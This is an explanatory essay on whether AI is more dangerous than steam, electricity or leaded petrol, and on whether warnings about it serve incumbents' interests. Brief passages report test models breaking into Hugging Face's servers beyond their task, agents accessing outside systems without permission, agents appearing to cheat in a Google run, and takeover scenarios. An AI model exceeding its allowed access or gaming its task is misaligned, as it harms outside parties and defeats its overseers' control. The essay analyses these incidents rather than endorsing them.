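# AI risk compared with the dangers of earlier industrial technologies, and the claim that alarm follows incumbents' interests

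## The two questions, and three meanings of "incumbent"

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, warned that such models could endanger humanity and said the industry should build them more slowly. Critics asked what the companies stood to gain from saying this.

Both the warning and the suspicion had precedents. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. Less than a decade later, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) cites both as forerunners of the present alarm. In May 2023 more than 350 executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction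 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gizmodo's *AI Leaders Sign One-Sentence Warning About 'The Risk of Extinction'* added that costly rules can benefit an established company because they burden its smaller rivals more.

The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether AI is more dangerous than steam, electricity or the motor car were, or dangerous in some way that they were not. The second is whether people's beliefs about that danger follow their interests. A belief can serve someone's interests and still be true. An American railway company in 1930 had a financial motive to call heavy trucks a menace to the roads, since trucks were taking its freight, but heavy trucks do wear out roads. Exposing the railway's motive would not show whether trucks cause that damage.

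Threat perception is how dangerous people believe a technology to be. In an interest-based explanation, people hold a view about a risk, or at least voice it, because the view serves their income, status or power.

### Whose position is at stake

An incumbent is anyone who holds a position that a change could take away. In arguments about AI, the word refers to three groups with little in common, and the claim that incumbents are alarmed because they are incumbents means something different for each.

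One group is the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Anthropic is an example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks the industry to slow down and governments to make every frontier company admit outside evaluators. The threat to Anthropic's position comes from smaller or later competitors, not from AI itself. So the accusation is that a seller exaggerates the danger of its own product, when most sellers play it down. For this to make sense, the alarm has to bring the company something worth more than the customers and goodwill it may lose, such as a rule that newcomers cannot afford to follow. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, describes the top companies as building a wall around their sector and "using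 the safety as the reason".

Firms and professions that AI may displace are incumbents in the more familiar sense. Suppose a translators' association lobbied for a law allowing only licensed humans to translate the leaflets in medicine boxes, arguing that software makes fatal mistakes. Its members would gain from the law even if the software were no worse than they are. The suspicion here is that people exaggerate the danger of a rival's product, and they have an obvious motive to do so. If this is right in general, alarm about AI should be highest among people whose work is most exposed to it. The case against Anthropic doesn't imply that prediction.

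"Incumbent" can also mean humanity as a whole. In 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered figures as politically different as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon in Washington. He told Scripps News, in *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, that they were all people, with "common human interests" under threat. More than a million people have signed the resulting declaration, which asks among other things that AI remain under meaningful human control.

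The economist Robin Hanson is less sympathetic to the same interest. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that even without a sudden AI takeover, we should by default expect descendants with more power than we have and values unlike ours, and that fear of AI is closely related to fear of that future. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes part of the alarm to prejudice against "a metal mind" and part to fear of change.

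In this version, the charge against humanity is partiality, a species' preference for its own continued rule, rather than profiteering. A company could profit from a false alarm, but humanity as a whole would gain nothing from one and would bear the cost of the precautions. The danger people fear is the loss of their position, so pointing out their interest in keeping it does not suggest that anyone made the danger up. The remaining questions are how likely the loss is and whether it would be as bad as those who stand to lose suppose.

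The same person can belong to more than one group. A programmer at Anthropic owns part of a frontier developer, does work that AI may take over, and is human. People can also have an interest in reassuring others about AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on, agreed with President Trump that there had been too much alarmism about AI, during a phone call on a conference stage.

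### Which danger

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a survey of AI researchers that used nearly the same terms: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

People fear several kinds of harm from AI. Amodei lists serious economic disruption, including job losses, alongside misuse and the loss of control over AI systems. Misuse is harm that a person directs. Anthropic reported in 2025, for example, that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to target about 30 companies and government agencies. Harm can also happen by accident, without anyone intending it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, going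 well beyond their task.

Misuse and accident describe how a harm comes about, while "existential" describes how large and lasting it is, so the categories overlap. ABC7 sorts doomsday scenarios into those where a self-improving AI ends up controlling people and those where a rogue state or a criminal uses AI, for instance to make and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. An accident can also be small. Amodei grants that the Hugging Face break-in hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults could seize the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that worse could follow if AI gained power without safeguards. A loss of hundreds of billions of dollars would be a catastrophe, but not by itself an existential one.

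How useful the industrial revolution is as a comparison depends on which AI risk is being discussed. The comparison is natural for job loss, because machines have taken over paid work many times and historians can look up what happened next. It holds fairly well for ordinary accidents. Engineers learned from burst boilers and car crashes, and that method works as long as the failures are small enough to survive. The comparison holds partly for misuse, since criminals and armies used earlier inventions too, but how closely it holds depends on how much damage the invention lets one person do.

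The comparison with earlier technologies is least useful for judging existential risk. No steam engine could have taken control of a country, and the historical record could not include human extinction because nobody would have been left to keep it. Humanity's survival of steam and electricity is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will cause extinction, and it does not support the claim that AI can.

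The danger of AI can change, so a comparison with earlier technologies cannot treat it as a fixed quantity. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems, and on whether anyone can make them withhold one, rather than being a set chance of disaster. Readers who are sceptical of Amodei's company can still accept this point.

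Anyone who alleges exaggeration also has to specify which danger they mean. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Los Angeles Times that talk of existential risk draws attention away from systems that militaries already use to kill people. If she is right, a company can overstate one danger while understating another.

### Capture, and the bootleggers

Amodei notes that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of "regulatory capture", in which a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Writers usually trace the idea to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there and that others had described captured agencies before him.

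Stigler's central thesis was that an industry, as a rule, obtains its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists of the time assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public. The state has the power to coerce, which no company has, and an industry can get a political party to use that power on its behalf in return for votes and money. This bargain survives in a democracy because its costs are spread over many people. Stigler estimated that American oil import quotas cost $5 billion a year or more, but no single motorist lost enough to make studying them worthwhile.

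Stigler argues that an industry may want the state to provide subsidies, control the entry of new rivals, act against substitutes, or fix prices. Cash subsidies are less attractive than they look because every newcomer would claim a share. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, and he observed that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Critics suspect frontier developers of wanting this kind of control. The imaginary translators want a measure against a substitute, like Stigler's butter producers, who wanted margarine suppressed, or the building unions that used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials.

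Stigler's most detailed case is the truck, a new technology that threatened the incumbent railways. By the early 1930s every American state regulated the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks to carry 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the train. Stigler compared the limits for four-wheel trucks across 48 states with the number of trucks on farms, the share of roads with a good surface, and the average length of a railway haul. He included haul length because trucks took business from trains mainly over short distances. All three factors were related to the limits in the way he expected, and together they accounted for about half of the variation between states. With the other factors held constant, states where the average haul was 100 miles longer had weight limits nearly 3,000 pounds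 higher.

Railway influence may explain why states with long rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, but Carrigan and Coglianese relay another explanation. Those states tend to be thinly populated, so legislators may have allowed heavier trucks because they endangered fewer people. Stigler also included road surfaces to represent public concern about highway damage, so in his own model stricter limits can reflect real damage as well as the railways' interests. Carrigan and Coglianese object that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. They also think he goes much too far in saying that industries "as a rule" acquire regulation for their own benefit, since businesses often fight costly regulations and lose, and since within about ten years of his article the United States had removed much of the airline and trucking regulation that was supposed to shelter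 those industries.

A rule can serve both interests at once. Sam Peltzman, the economist who turned Stigler's argument into a formal model, gives the example of drug approval in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Requiring proof that a medicine is safe and effective may well be good for patients, but the proof is expensive, and a large established firm can afford it far more easily than a small one.

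Bruce Yandle developed a related idea from his work as a government economist. From 1976 he reviewed proposed federal regulations, ready to point out their waste, and was puzzled to find that people in the affected industries sometimes feared he would get rid of them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the laws that shut American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold untaxed liquor illegally, supported them because they closed the legal competition one day a week. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, adds that the bootleggers' financial interest might never have been enough to win the ban without the Baptists' moral case. Yandle thought such coalitions did best where the public already had a serious concern to address.

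So the theory requires sincere Baptists. It also leaves open how much harm drink does, which is easy to forget once somebody has pointed out a bootlegger. With AI, it is difficult even to tell the Baptists from the bootleggers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says and that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic, which would make Amodei both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

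### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Karpf makes what can be called the descriptive claim, that interests shape what people believe or say about the danger of AI. The debunking claim goes further and concludes that the danger is therefore not real, or is much smaller than they say. Karpf does not draw that conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and wants the government to do the regulating. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, also takes the warnings of extinction seriously while distrusting the executives who he thinks have the most money at stake. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also says the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

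Trump himself takes a debunking view, and has called the talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who co-chairs his council of science advisers, attributes the calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Alexander disputes the descriptive claim, at least as an account of the companies' warnings, arguing that their leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies to enrich. Sincere people are often wrong, though, so the danger could still be small even if he is right about their motives.

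A debunker who infers from the speakers' motives that their warnings are false needs a further premise, roughly that they would have said the same had there been no danger, and that nobody else has good evidence of one. Daniel Kokotajlo distrusts the companies' motives but believes the danger is real. He left OpenAI in 2024 over fears for humanity's survival, and he now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander. He also told the Los Angeles Times that all the companies' talk of caution is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to do something about the danger.

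## How interests shaped alarm about earlier technologies

The railways Stigler described lobbied against trucks to protect their existing income. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow worked out how such income changes a firm's attitude to an invention.

An established firm gains less from an innovation than a newcomer does, because the innovation destroys profits the firm already has. Economists call this the replacement effect. For example, if a firm earns 80 million dollars a year from an old method of production and could earn 100 million from a better one, switching would add only 20 million. A newcomer that took over the market with the better method would gain the whole 100 million, since it has no old profits to lose.

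Arrow's established firm faced no rivals, so the effect only made it slow to innovate. A firm that does face a newcomer could lose all 80 million, so it would make sense to pay up to 80 million a year to keep the newcomer out. The newcomer would pay up to 100 million to get in, which should be enough to outbid the firm, but it has no profits yet and may not exist when the legislature votes. Buyers would gain the most, say 200 million a year from lower prices. But that is 20 dollars each for 10 million people, and few of them will lobby a legislator for that. So the firm may well win, although the new method would leave everyone together 220 million better off (200 million for buyers plus 100 million for the newcomer, minus the firm's 80 million).

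If an established firm can buy or copy the new method before the newcomer arrives, it is choosing between 100 million and nothing, so it will hurry to switch to the method rather than block it. Blocking appeals most to a firm that cannot get the new method, perhaps because someone else owns the patent.

This arithmetic does not depend on whether the new method is dangerous. The firm could spend its 80 million on lawyers, political donations or price cuts. But it may prefer to warn the public that the new method kills people, because this can win over Yandle's Baptists, who would not campaign to protect a company's profits.

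### Losing money and losing power

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that groups block a technology more out of fear of losing political power than out of fear of losing income. People who lose income but have no power cannot block it. A ruling group that is sure of staying in power has little reason to, because it can tax what others gain. If an invention costs the group 80 million in rents and earns others 300 million, the group can recover its 80 million through taxes. Only people who have power and expect the technology to take it away have both the means and a reason to block it.

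Innovations often erode the advantages of already being in office, so rulers who fear replacement may block them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, call this a "political replacement effect". In their model, rulers are unlikely to block development when political competition is strong or when they are so entrenched that no invention could dislodge them. Blocking is more likely between these extremes. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002), in a working paper with the same title, add that threats from abroad may weaken rulers' motive to block development. They use the model to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary blocked development.

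Resistance to innovation also featured in the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, which went to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for explaining how innovation drives growth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warned in its press release, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), that established companies and interest groups will block innovation unless societies manage the conflicts it creates. According to the Nobel Prize's background essay, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), Mokyr, an economic historian, found that new technology often meets resistance from groups who feel it threatens their privileges. He credits institutions such as the British Parliament with giving these groups somewhere to bargain over change and fewer chances to block it.

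Aghion and Howitt built a mathematical model in 1992 in which firms displace one another. A patent gives a firm a monopoly until another firm invents something better. The model also gives a reason to doubt that resistance always harms everyone else, because part of a newcomer's profit is taken from the firm it displaces, which economists call "business stealing". In the example above, if the new method brought buyers no benefit, the newcomer would still earn 100 million a year, while society as a whole gained only 20 million. The newcomer might therefore spend more than 20 million a year on research to develop the method. Aghion and Howitt conclude that innovation can be too fast as well as too slow.

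The Nobel Prize essay also acknowledges that innovations can have serious harmful side effects. Mokyr thinks such harms sometimes prompt a search for solutions, so that technology corrects itself, but the essay's editors add that this often takes well-designed policy, as with pollution and antibiotic resistance. Interests also don't explain all resistance. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. The essay suggests that his idea might have had an earlier impact if he had been able to prove that bacteria existed.

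### Looking for traces of lobbying

Historians have described many interest groups that held up an invention, but individual cases cannot show how much difference such groups made overall. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2009) tried to measure this using data on the spread of 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. Nobody recorded how hard canal owners or telegraph companies lobbied across all those countries, so they had to look for indirect evidence of lobbying.

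They start with a bribe. The producer of an old technology offers the legislature a payment, C, to burden a new technology with heavy regulation. The politicians accept if

C ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S

Here b is what one period in office is worth to them, and 2 is the number of periods still ahead. β measures how much of their hold on office they keep after the regulation. It equals 1 if nobody punishes them for regulating and is lower if voters do. S is the cost of getting around other institutions, such as the courts. The old producer will pay at most one period's profit, because in this model the new technology eventually prevails anyway.

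Suppose the firm has 80 million to protect and a period in office is worth 50 million. In a country with inattentive voters (β = 0.9) and weak courts (S = 10 million), the politicians want at least 20 million, so the firm gets its regulation. With alert voters (β = 0.4) and strong courts (S = 30 million), they want 90 million, which is more than the regulation is worth to the firm.

Weak courts or a military government can therefore be expected to slow down a new technology only if the old one is close enough to compete. No lobby of couriers could have held off the telegraph, which cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. The telephone improved on the telegraph by less than a factor of three, so telegraph companies still had a business worth defending. Freight railways were a moderate improvement in countries where boats could already carry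 the coal and an enormous one elsewhere.

As Comin and Hobijn expected, each of their institutional measures made significantly more difference to technologies that had a competing predecessor than to those that had none. In a draft with the same title, Comin and Hobijn (2006) estimated that lobbies accounted for about half of the variation in how far technologies with a predecessor had spread, after allowing for the technology and the date.

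Comin and Hobijn illustrate the argument with China, where railways were opposed by owners of sailing junks and by officials who profited from shipping the rice tribute by canal. Opponents blew up bridges, and the authorities refused permits or made builders use domestic materials. By the end of the nineteenth century China had 829 kilometres of railway. Portugal, with about a hundredth of the area, had almost three times as much. Its government was about as undemocratic as China's, but Comin and Hobijn class it as a country without navigable rivers, so it had no comparable boat trade to defend.

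Comin and Hobijn never observe lobbying, which is the weakness of their method. They attribute to lobbies any extra delay that bad institutions cause for technologies with a predecessor, but another cause that worked the same way would produce the same results. They argue that it is hard to think of one. They also had to judge for themselves which technologies were close rivals. They measured the quality of the courts with scores from 1980 to 1983, although their data go back to 1788, and this measure was no longer statistically significant in some of the stricter checks. The results for their measure of how freely legislators could act were more robust.

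The study is also only indirect evidence about alarm, because it is about how fast technologies spread. Its data would look the same whether a canal owner slowed the railways by quietly bribing an official or by telling newspapers that trains were deadly.

### Scribes, Luddites and Captain Swing

Workers a machine could replace usually had less to spend than a canal owner, so they complained or fought. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice, published an attack on the printing press addressed to the Doge, who ignored him. He complained that cheap copies of Ovid were teaching girls to sin and that printers grew rich while writers lived like beasts. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* points out that his monastery earned much of its income from handwritten books.

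The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, met a harsher response. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking a capital offence. The industry employed as many as a million people, but active Luddites never numbered more than a few thousand, and recent historians describe them mainly as skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships. According to Transformer, the loudest complaints came from the people best able to make themselves heard, not necessarily those who lost the most. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the Luddites lost income but had too little political power to block anything.

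The workers who opposed mechanisation were right that the machines would destroy jobs like theirs. Some 250,000 handloom jobs disappeared between 1820 and 1860 (Skidelsky 2023, *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse*), although income per head in Britain rose over the same period. The economist David Ricardo, who did not depend on weaving for his living, wrote that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

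The Captain Swing riots allow a better test, because some parishes had threshing machines and others did not. Starting in Kent in August 1830, farm labourers rioted more than 3,000 times across 45 counties. Threshing grain by hand had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do the work of five, and a water-powered one let one worker do the work of ten. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

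Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines using old farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. Many of the advertisements were for farms that came with a thresher. Across 9,674 parishes, rioters struck 13.6 percent of those with no known machine and 26.1 percent of those with at least one.

The difference alone doesn't show that machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying a thresher, which would hide part of the effect, and something else about a parish might have attracted both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth used soil type to address these problems. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which British farmers preferred to sow on light soils, so heavy clay kept machines out for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines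 as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer riots, although soil had made no clear difference to unrest before 1830. Counting only the differences in machine ownership that soil explains, they estimate that one extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots in a parish.

That figure is more than sixteen times what they get from a direct comparison, which gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine. They attribute the gap partly to machines missing from their records, which were certainly poor, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher had advertised one. But the soil method works only if wheat land affected riots solely through machines. Wheat districts may have differed in some other way that nobody recorded, such as how much other work they offered in winter, so the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

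The association between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to graze animals. Voth compared the riots to a wildfire, telling the American Economic Association that someone will always start one, so the question is what conditions allowed it to spread.

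The 2017 working paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article does not repeat this finding. If it is correct, people with almost no political power delayed the spread of the machines by making them risky to own.

The Swing riots support the descriptive claim that alarm follows interests, since unrest followed the threat to people's wages, but they don't support the debunking claim that such alarm can therefore be dismissed. Winter unemployment in 1834 was 7.6 percent where threshers had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere, so the labourers' fear was reasonable. Their stake made them attend to a harm that the landowners, whose profits the machines increased, could overlook.

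### Four companies and industries

The labourers feared for themselves, whereas a company that warns about a rival's product or defends its own is trying to change what other people fear, and its motives deserve more suspicion than theirs.

By the mid-1880s Thomas Edison had built his electrical business on direct current. At the low voltages he used, it could serve customers only within about a mile of the power station. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling alternating current, which could travel much farther because transformers raised the voltage for transmission and lowered it again near the customer. Edison had patents, generators and buried copper cable for direct current, so he was in much the same position as the firm with 80 million to lose.

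In 1888 Edison's company published a pamphlet warning that its rivals' systems were dangerous. That summer Harold Brown, an engineer campaigning against alternating current, killed dogs with it in front of an audience in New York, after preparing his experiments at Edison's laboratory. Brown also helped get alternating current adopted for the new electric chair, which New York first used in 1890, with Westinghouse generators. By then the New York *Sun* had printed letters from Brown's office showing that Edison's company was helping him. Edison wrote in the *North American Review* in 1889 that he would like to prohibit alternating currents entirely, calling them "as unnecessary as they are dangerous".

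Edison was right that alternating current was dangerous. In October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died among the overhead wires of Manhattan while a crowd watched. At the same voltage, alternating current at power-supply frequencies is more likely than direct current to stop the heart. But Edison was wrong to call alternating current unnecessary. Engineers learned to insulate, ground and bury the wires, and it became the standard. He also seems to have believed his own warnings, since he predicted in a private letter in 1886 that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months.

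The dairy industry had a weaker case against margarine, which a French chemist invented in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter. The industry had a clear motive, because lower margarine sales helped keep butter prices up. American dairymen told Congress that manufacturers made margarine from filthy fat and diseased animals. Congress responded in 1886 with a tax of two cents a pound and a licence fee of 600 dollars a year for manufacturers, and in 1902 it raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents. Some states banned yellow colouring, and a few required sellers to dye margarine pink. The federal taxes lasted until 1950.

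The dairymen's one sound complaint was that shopkeepers passed margarine off as butter, which honest labels would have fixed. They had little evidence for their claims about health, and they fought people who had evidence on the subject. In 1943 Oswald Brownlee, an economist at Iowa State College, wrote in a pamphlet on wartime food supply that margarine compared well with butter in nutrition. Dairy groups demanded a retraction, the college withdrew the pamphlet for revision, and the head of Brownlee's department, Theodore Schultz, left for Chicago.

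Margarine later turned out to be harmful in a way that nobody had suggested in 1886. In the twentieth century manufacturers began to harden vegetable oils with hydrogen, which creates trans fats, and in the 1990s researchers linked these to heart disease. This doesn't vindicate the dairymen, who had attacked a different product, made mostly from beef fat, for different reasons.

DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), first opposed limits on these gases, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, and later supported them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont replied that this was unproven. It promised in advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger to health, but opposed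 new restrictions for the next decade. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. DuPont began to support international limits in 1986, a year before governments agreed on them in the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, less than three weeks after its chief executive had told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts.

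DuPont's interests had changed in the meantime. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many chemical companies could make, while the substitutes would sell for several times the price, and DuPont was well placed to supply them. It therefore stood to gain from a worldwide limit, which would force customers to switch and stop competitors from undercutting the substitutes with CFCs.

The evidence had also changed. Nine days before DuPont's announcement, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Profit and evidence both gave DuPont reasons to act at almost the same time, so the timing doesn't show which one led to its decision. CFCs had been destroying ozone even while DuPont doubted it. The ozone layer has begun to recover since governments phased out CFCs.

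Thomas Midgley, the engineer who led the invention of CFC refrigerants, had earlier developed leaded petrol. Working for General Motors in 1921, he found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Alcohol also worked, but the company could not patent it. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the lead additive. That October five workers who handled it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Midgley had spent part of the previous year recovering from lead poisoning himself, but he met reporters, poured the fluid over his hands and breathed in its vapour to show that it was safe.

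At a conference that the US Surgeon General called in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, warned that exhaust from leaded gasoline would slowly poison the public. Neither sold a competing product. The manufacturers answered that nobody had shown any harm to motorists or passers-by. For the next four decades, much of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded. He maintained that the body naturally contained some lead and could tolerate low levels of it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued from his own measurements that people in industrial countries carried about a hundred times the natural amount.

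Hamilton and Henderson were right. The United States began to phase lead out of petrol in the 1970s, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Researchers have since linked even low exposure to reduced intelligence in children. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. In this case the people with money at stake were offering reassurance, so anyone who looked for self-interest only among those raising the alarm would have missed it.

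| Who spoke | What they said | What they stood to gain | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison | Alternating current is deadly and should be banned | Protection for his direct-current business | Yes, but engineers could control it |
| Dairy industry | Margarine is unwholesome | A higher price for butter | Largely not at the time, though the fraud was real |
| DuPont, before 1986 | The harm from CFCs is unproven | Continued CFC sales | Yes |
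| DuPont, from 1986 | The world should limit CFCs | A market for substitutes | Yes |
| Makers of leaded petrol | Lead in petrol is harmless to the public | Income from a patented additive | Yes, and severe |

In every row the message suited the speaker's interest, but the last column does not follow from the one before it. Four chosen cases also cannot show how often self-interested warnings or denials turn out to be true. These cases are famous partly because somebody died or somebody's letters became public. If a company frightened the public away from a harmless invention and nobody ever sold it again, historians may have no reason to write about it. Estimating a frequency would require listing technologies without regard to how the warnings about them turned out, then checking every warning and denial.

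## How AI differs from earlier industrial technologies as a source of danger

Edison had a commercial motive for warning that alternating current killed people, but engineers had to study the current to find out whether he was right. Judging AI also requires studying the technology, and comparing it with steam, electricity and nuclear power helps show which of its dangers are new. A difference matters here only if it makes harm more likely, larger or harder to undo.

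### Speed of improvement and adoption

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. James Watt's engine, which did the same work with about a quarter of the coal, went on the market in 1776, more than sixty years later.

AI moves faster than earlier industrial technologies did. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, put the gap between the most capable models and those available to the public at a few months at most. This estimate reflects how quickly others catch up with the leaders and doesn't measure the leaders' own progress. But it means that after one company develops a dangerous ability, that ability may become widely available before a legislature has held a hearing on it.

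Nuclear weapons also developed quickly, so speed alone does not set AI apart. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan less than seven years later, in August 1945. But the bombs came from a crash programme under one government, and no private customer could buy them.

New inventions have usually taken decades to spread.

| Technology | Starting point | How far it had spread |
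|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Around 1830, steam gave British industry about as much power as water did |
| Electricity | Edison's first New York power station, 1882 | About a third of American homes in 1920 |
| Nuclear power | Calder Hall power station, England, 1956 | About 17 percent of the world's electricity in 1996, and about 9 percent in 2024 |
| Personal computers | First mass-market model | 20 percent of American adults within three years |
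| Generative AI | First mass-market chatbot, 2022 | 40 percent of American adults by August 2024 |

The rows measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison. The last two come from Narayanan and Kapoor, and *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to them, quotes their caveats. Most of the 40 percent used AI so little that it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. A computer was also expensive, while trying a chatbot cost little or nothing. AI spread quickly partly because it reached people through telephones, cables and computers they already had.

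A fault in a new AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, whereas a fault in a new boiler design could reach only the few mills that had installed it. In July 2025, an untested update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours before the company took it down.

### Muscle and judgement

For its first century, the steam engine had only a few uses, mostly pumping water out of mines and driving mills. Electricity proved useful almost everywhere. Nuclear fission, though powerful, still has a narrow range of uses, mainly power generation, bombs, ships and medicine.

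AI is closer to electricity in this respect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, collected surveys from 2024 and 2025 to show how widely AI was already used. In one, 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. A third found that 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The surveys did not measure how much weight people gave to the answers, but this range of uses would make a single safety code harder to write for AI than for boilers.

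AI also differs in taking over cognitive work, whereas earlier machines such as the threshing machine took over physical work. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that he expects AI to transform cognitive work as earlier machines transformed mechanical work, and that we can therefore learn a lot from history. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the opposite conclusion, because people displaced from physical work moved to cognitive jobs, and it is not obvious where they would move if machines took over those jobs too.

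Human judgement was one of the safeguards on earlier machines. A stoker who saw the pressure rising could damp the fire. A machine that replaces the stoker's judgement as well as his labour removes that safeguard, unless someone stays to supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay, and think that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. That would help only if the supervisors can follow what the AI is doing, and someone who approves a thousand lines of computer code a minute is not checking them.

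### Acting without instruction

An AI system can look for another way to reach a goal when the first is blocked, which a steam engine's governor or a nuclear reactor cannot do. Machines adjusted themselves and ran out of control long before AI. From 1788 Watt fitted his engines with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that closed the steam valve when the engine ran too fast. In 1986 the reactor at Chernobyl ran out of control when its power surged within seconds.

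An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running programs or searching the internet, and choose each step based on the result of the last. In May 2026 Google claimed that a few dozen agents working together had built a whole operating system from a single prompt, at a cost of $916.92.

Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found several problems with the claim. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google did not define what counted as human help, and it published neither the code nor the logs. It also reported no check on whether the agents had copied existing code, although students often write small operating systems for coursework and post them online. Google did say that the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, after which it added safeguards and ran the task again. Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that the experiment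 adds to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

In 2026, AI agents under test also accessed outside computer systems without permission. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) lists one such incident among the triggers of that September's alarm.

An agent can be dangerous in this way without having wishes of its own, simply by pursuing a task through steps that nobody foresaw. Watt could list everything his governor might do because it only turned one valve, whereas an agent on the internet can act in more ways than anyone could list.

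### A part in its own development

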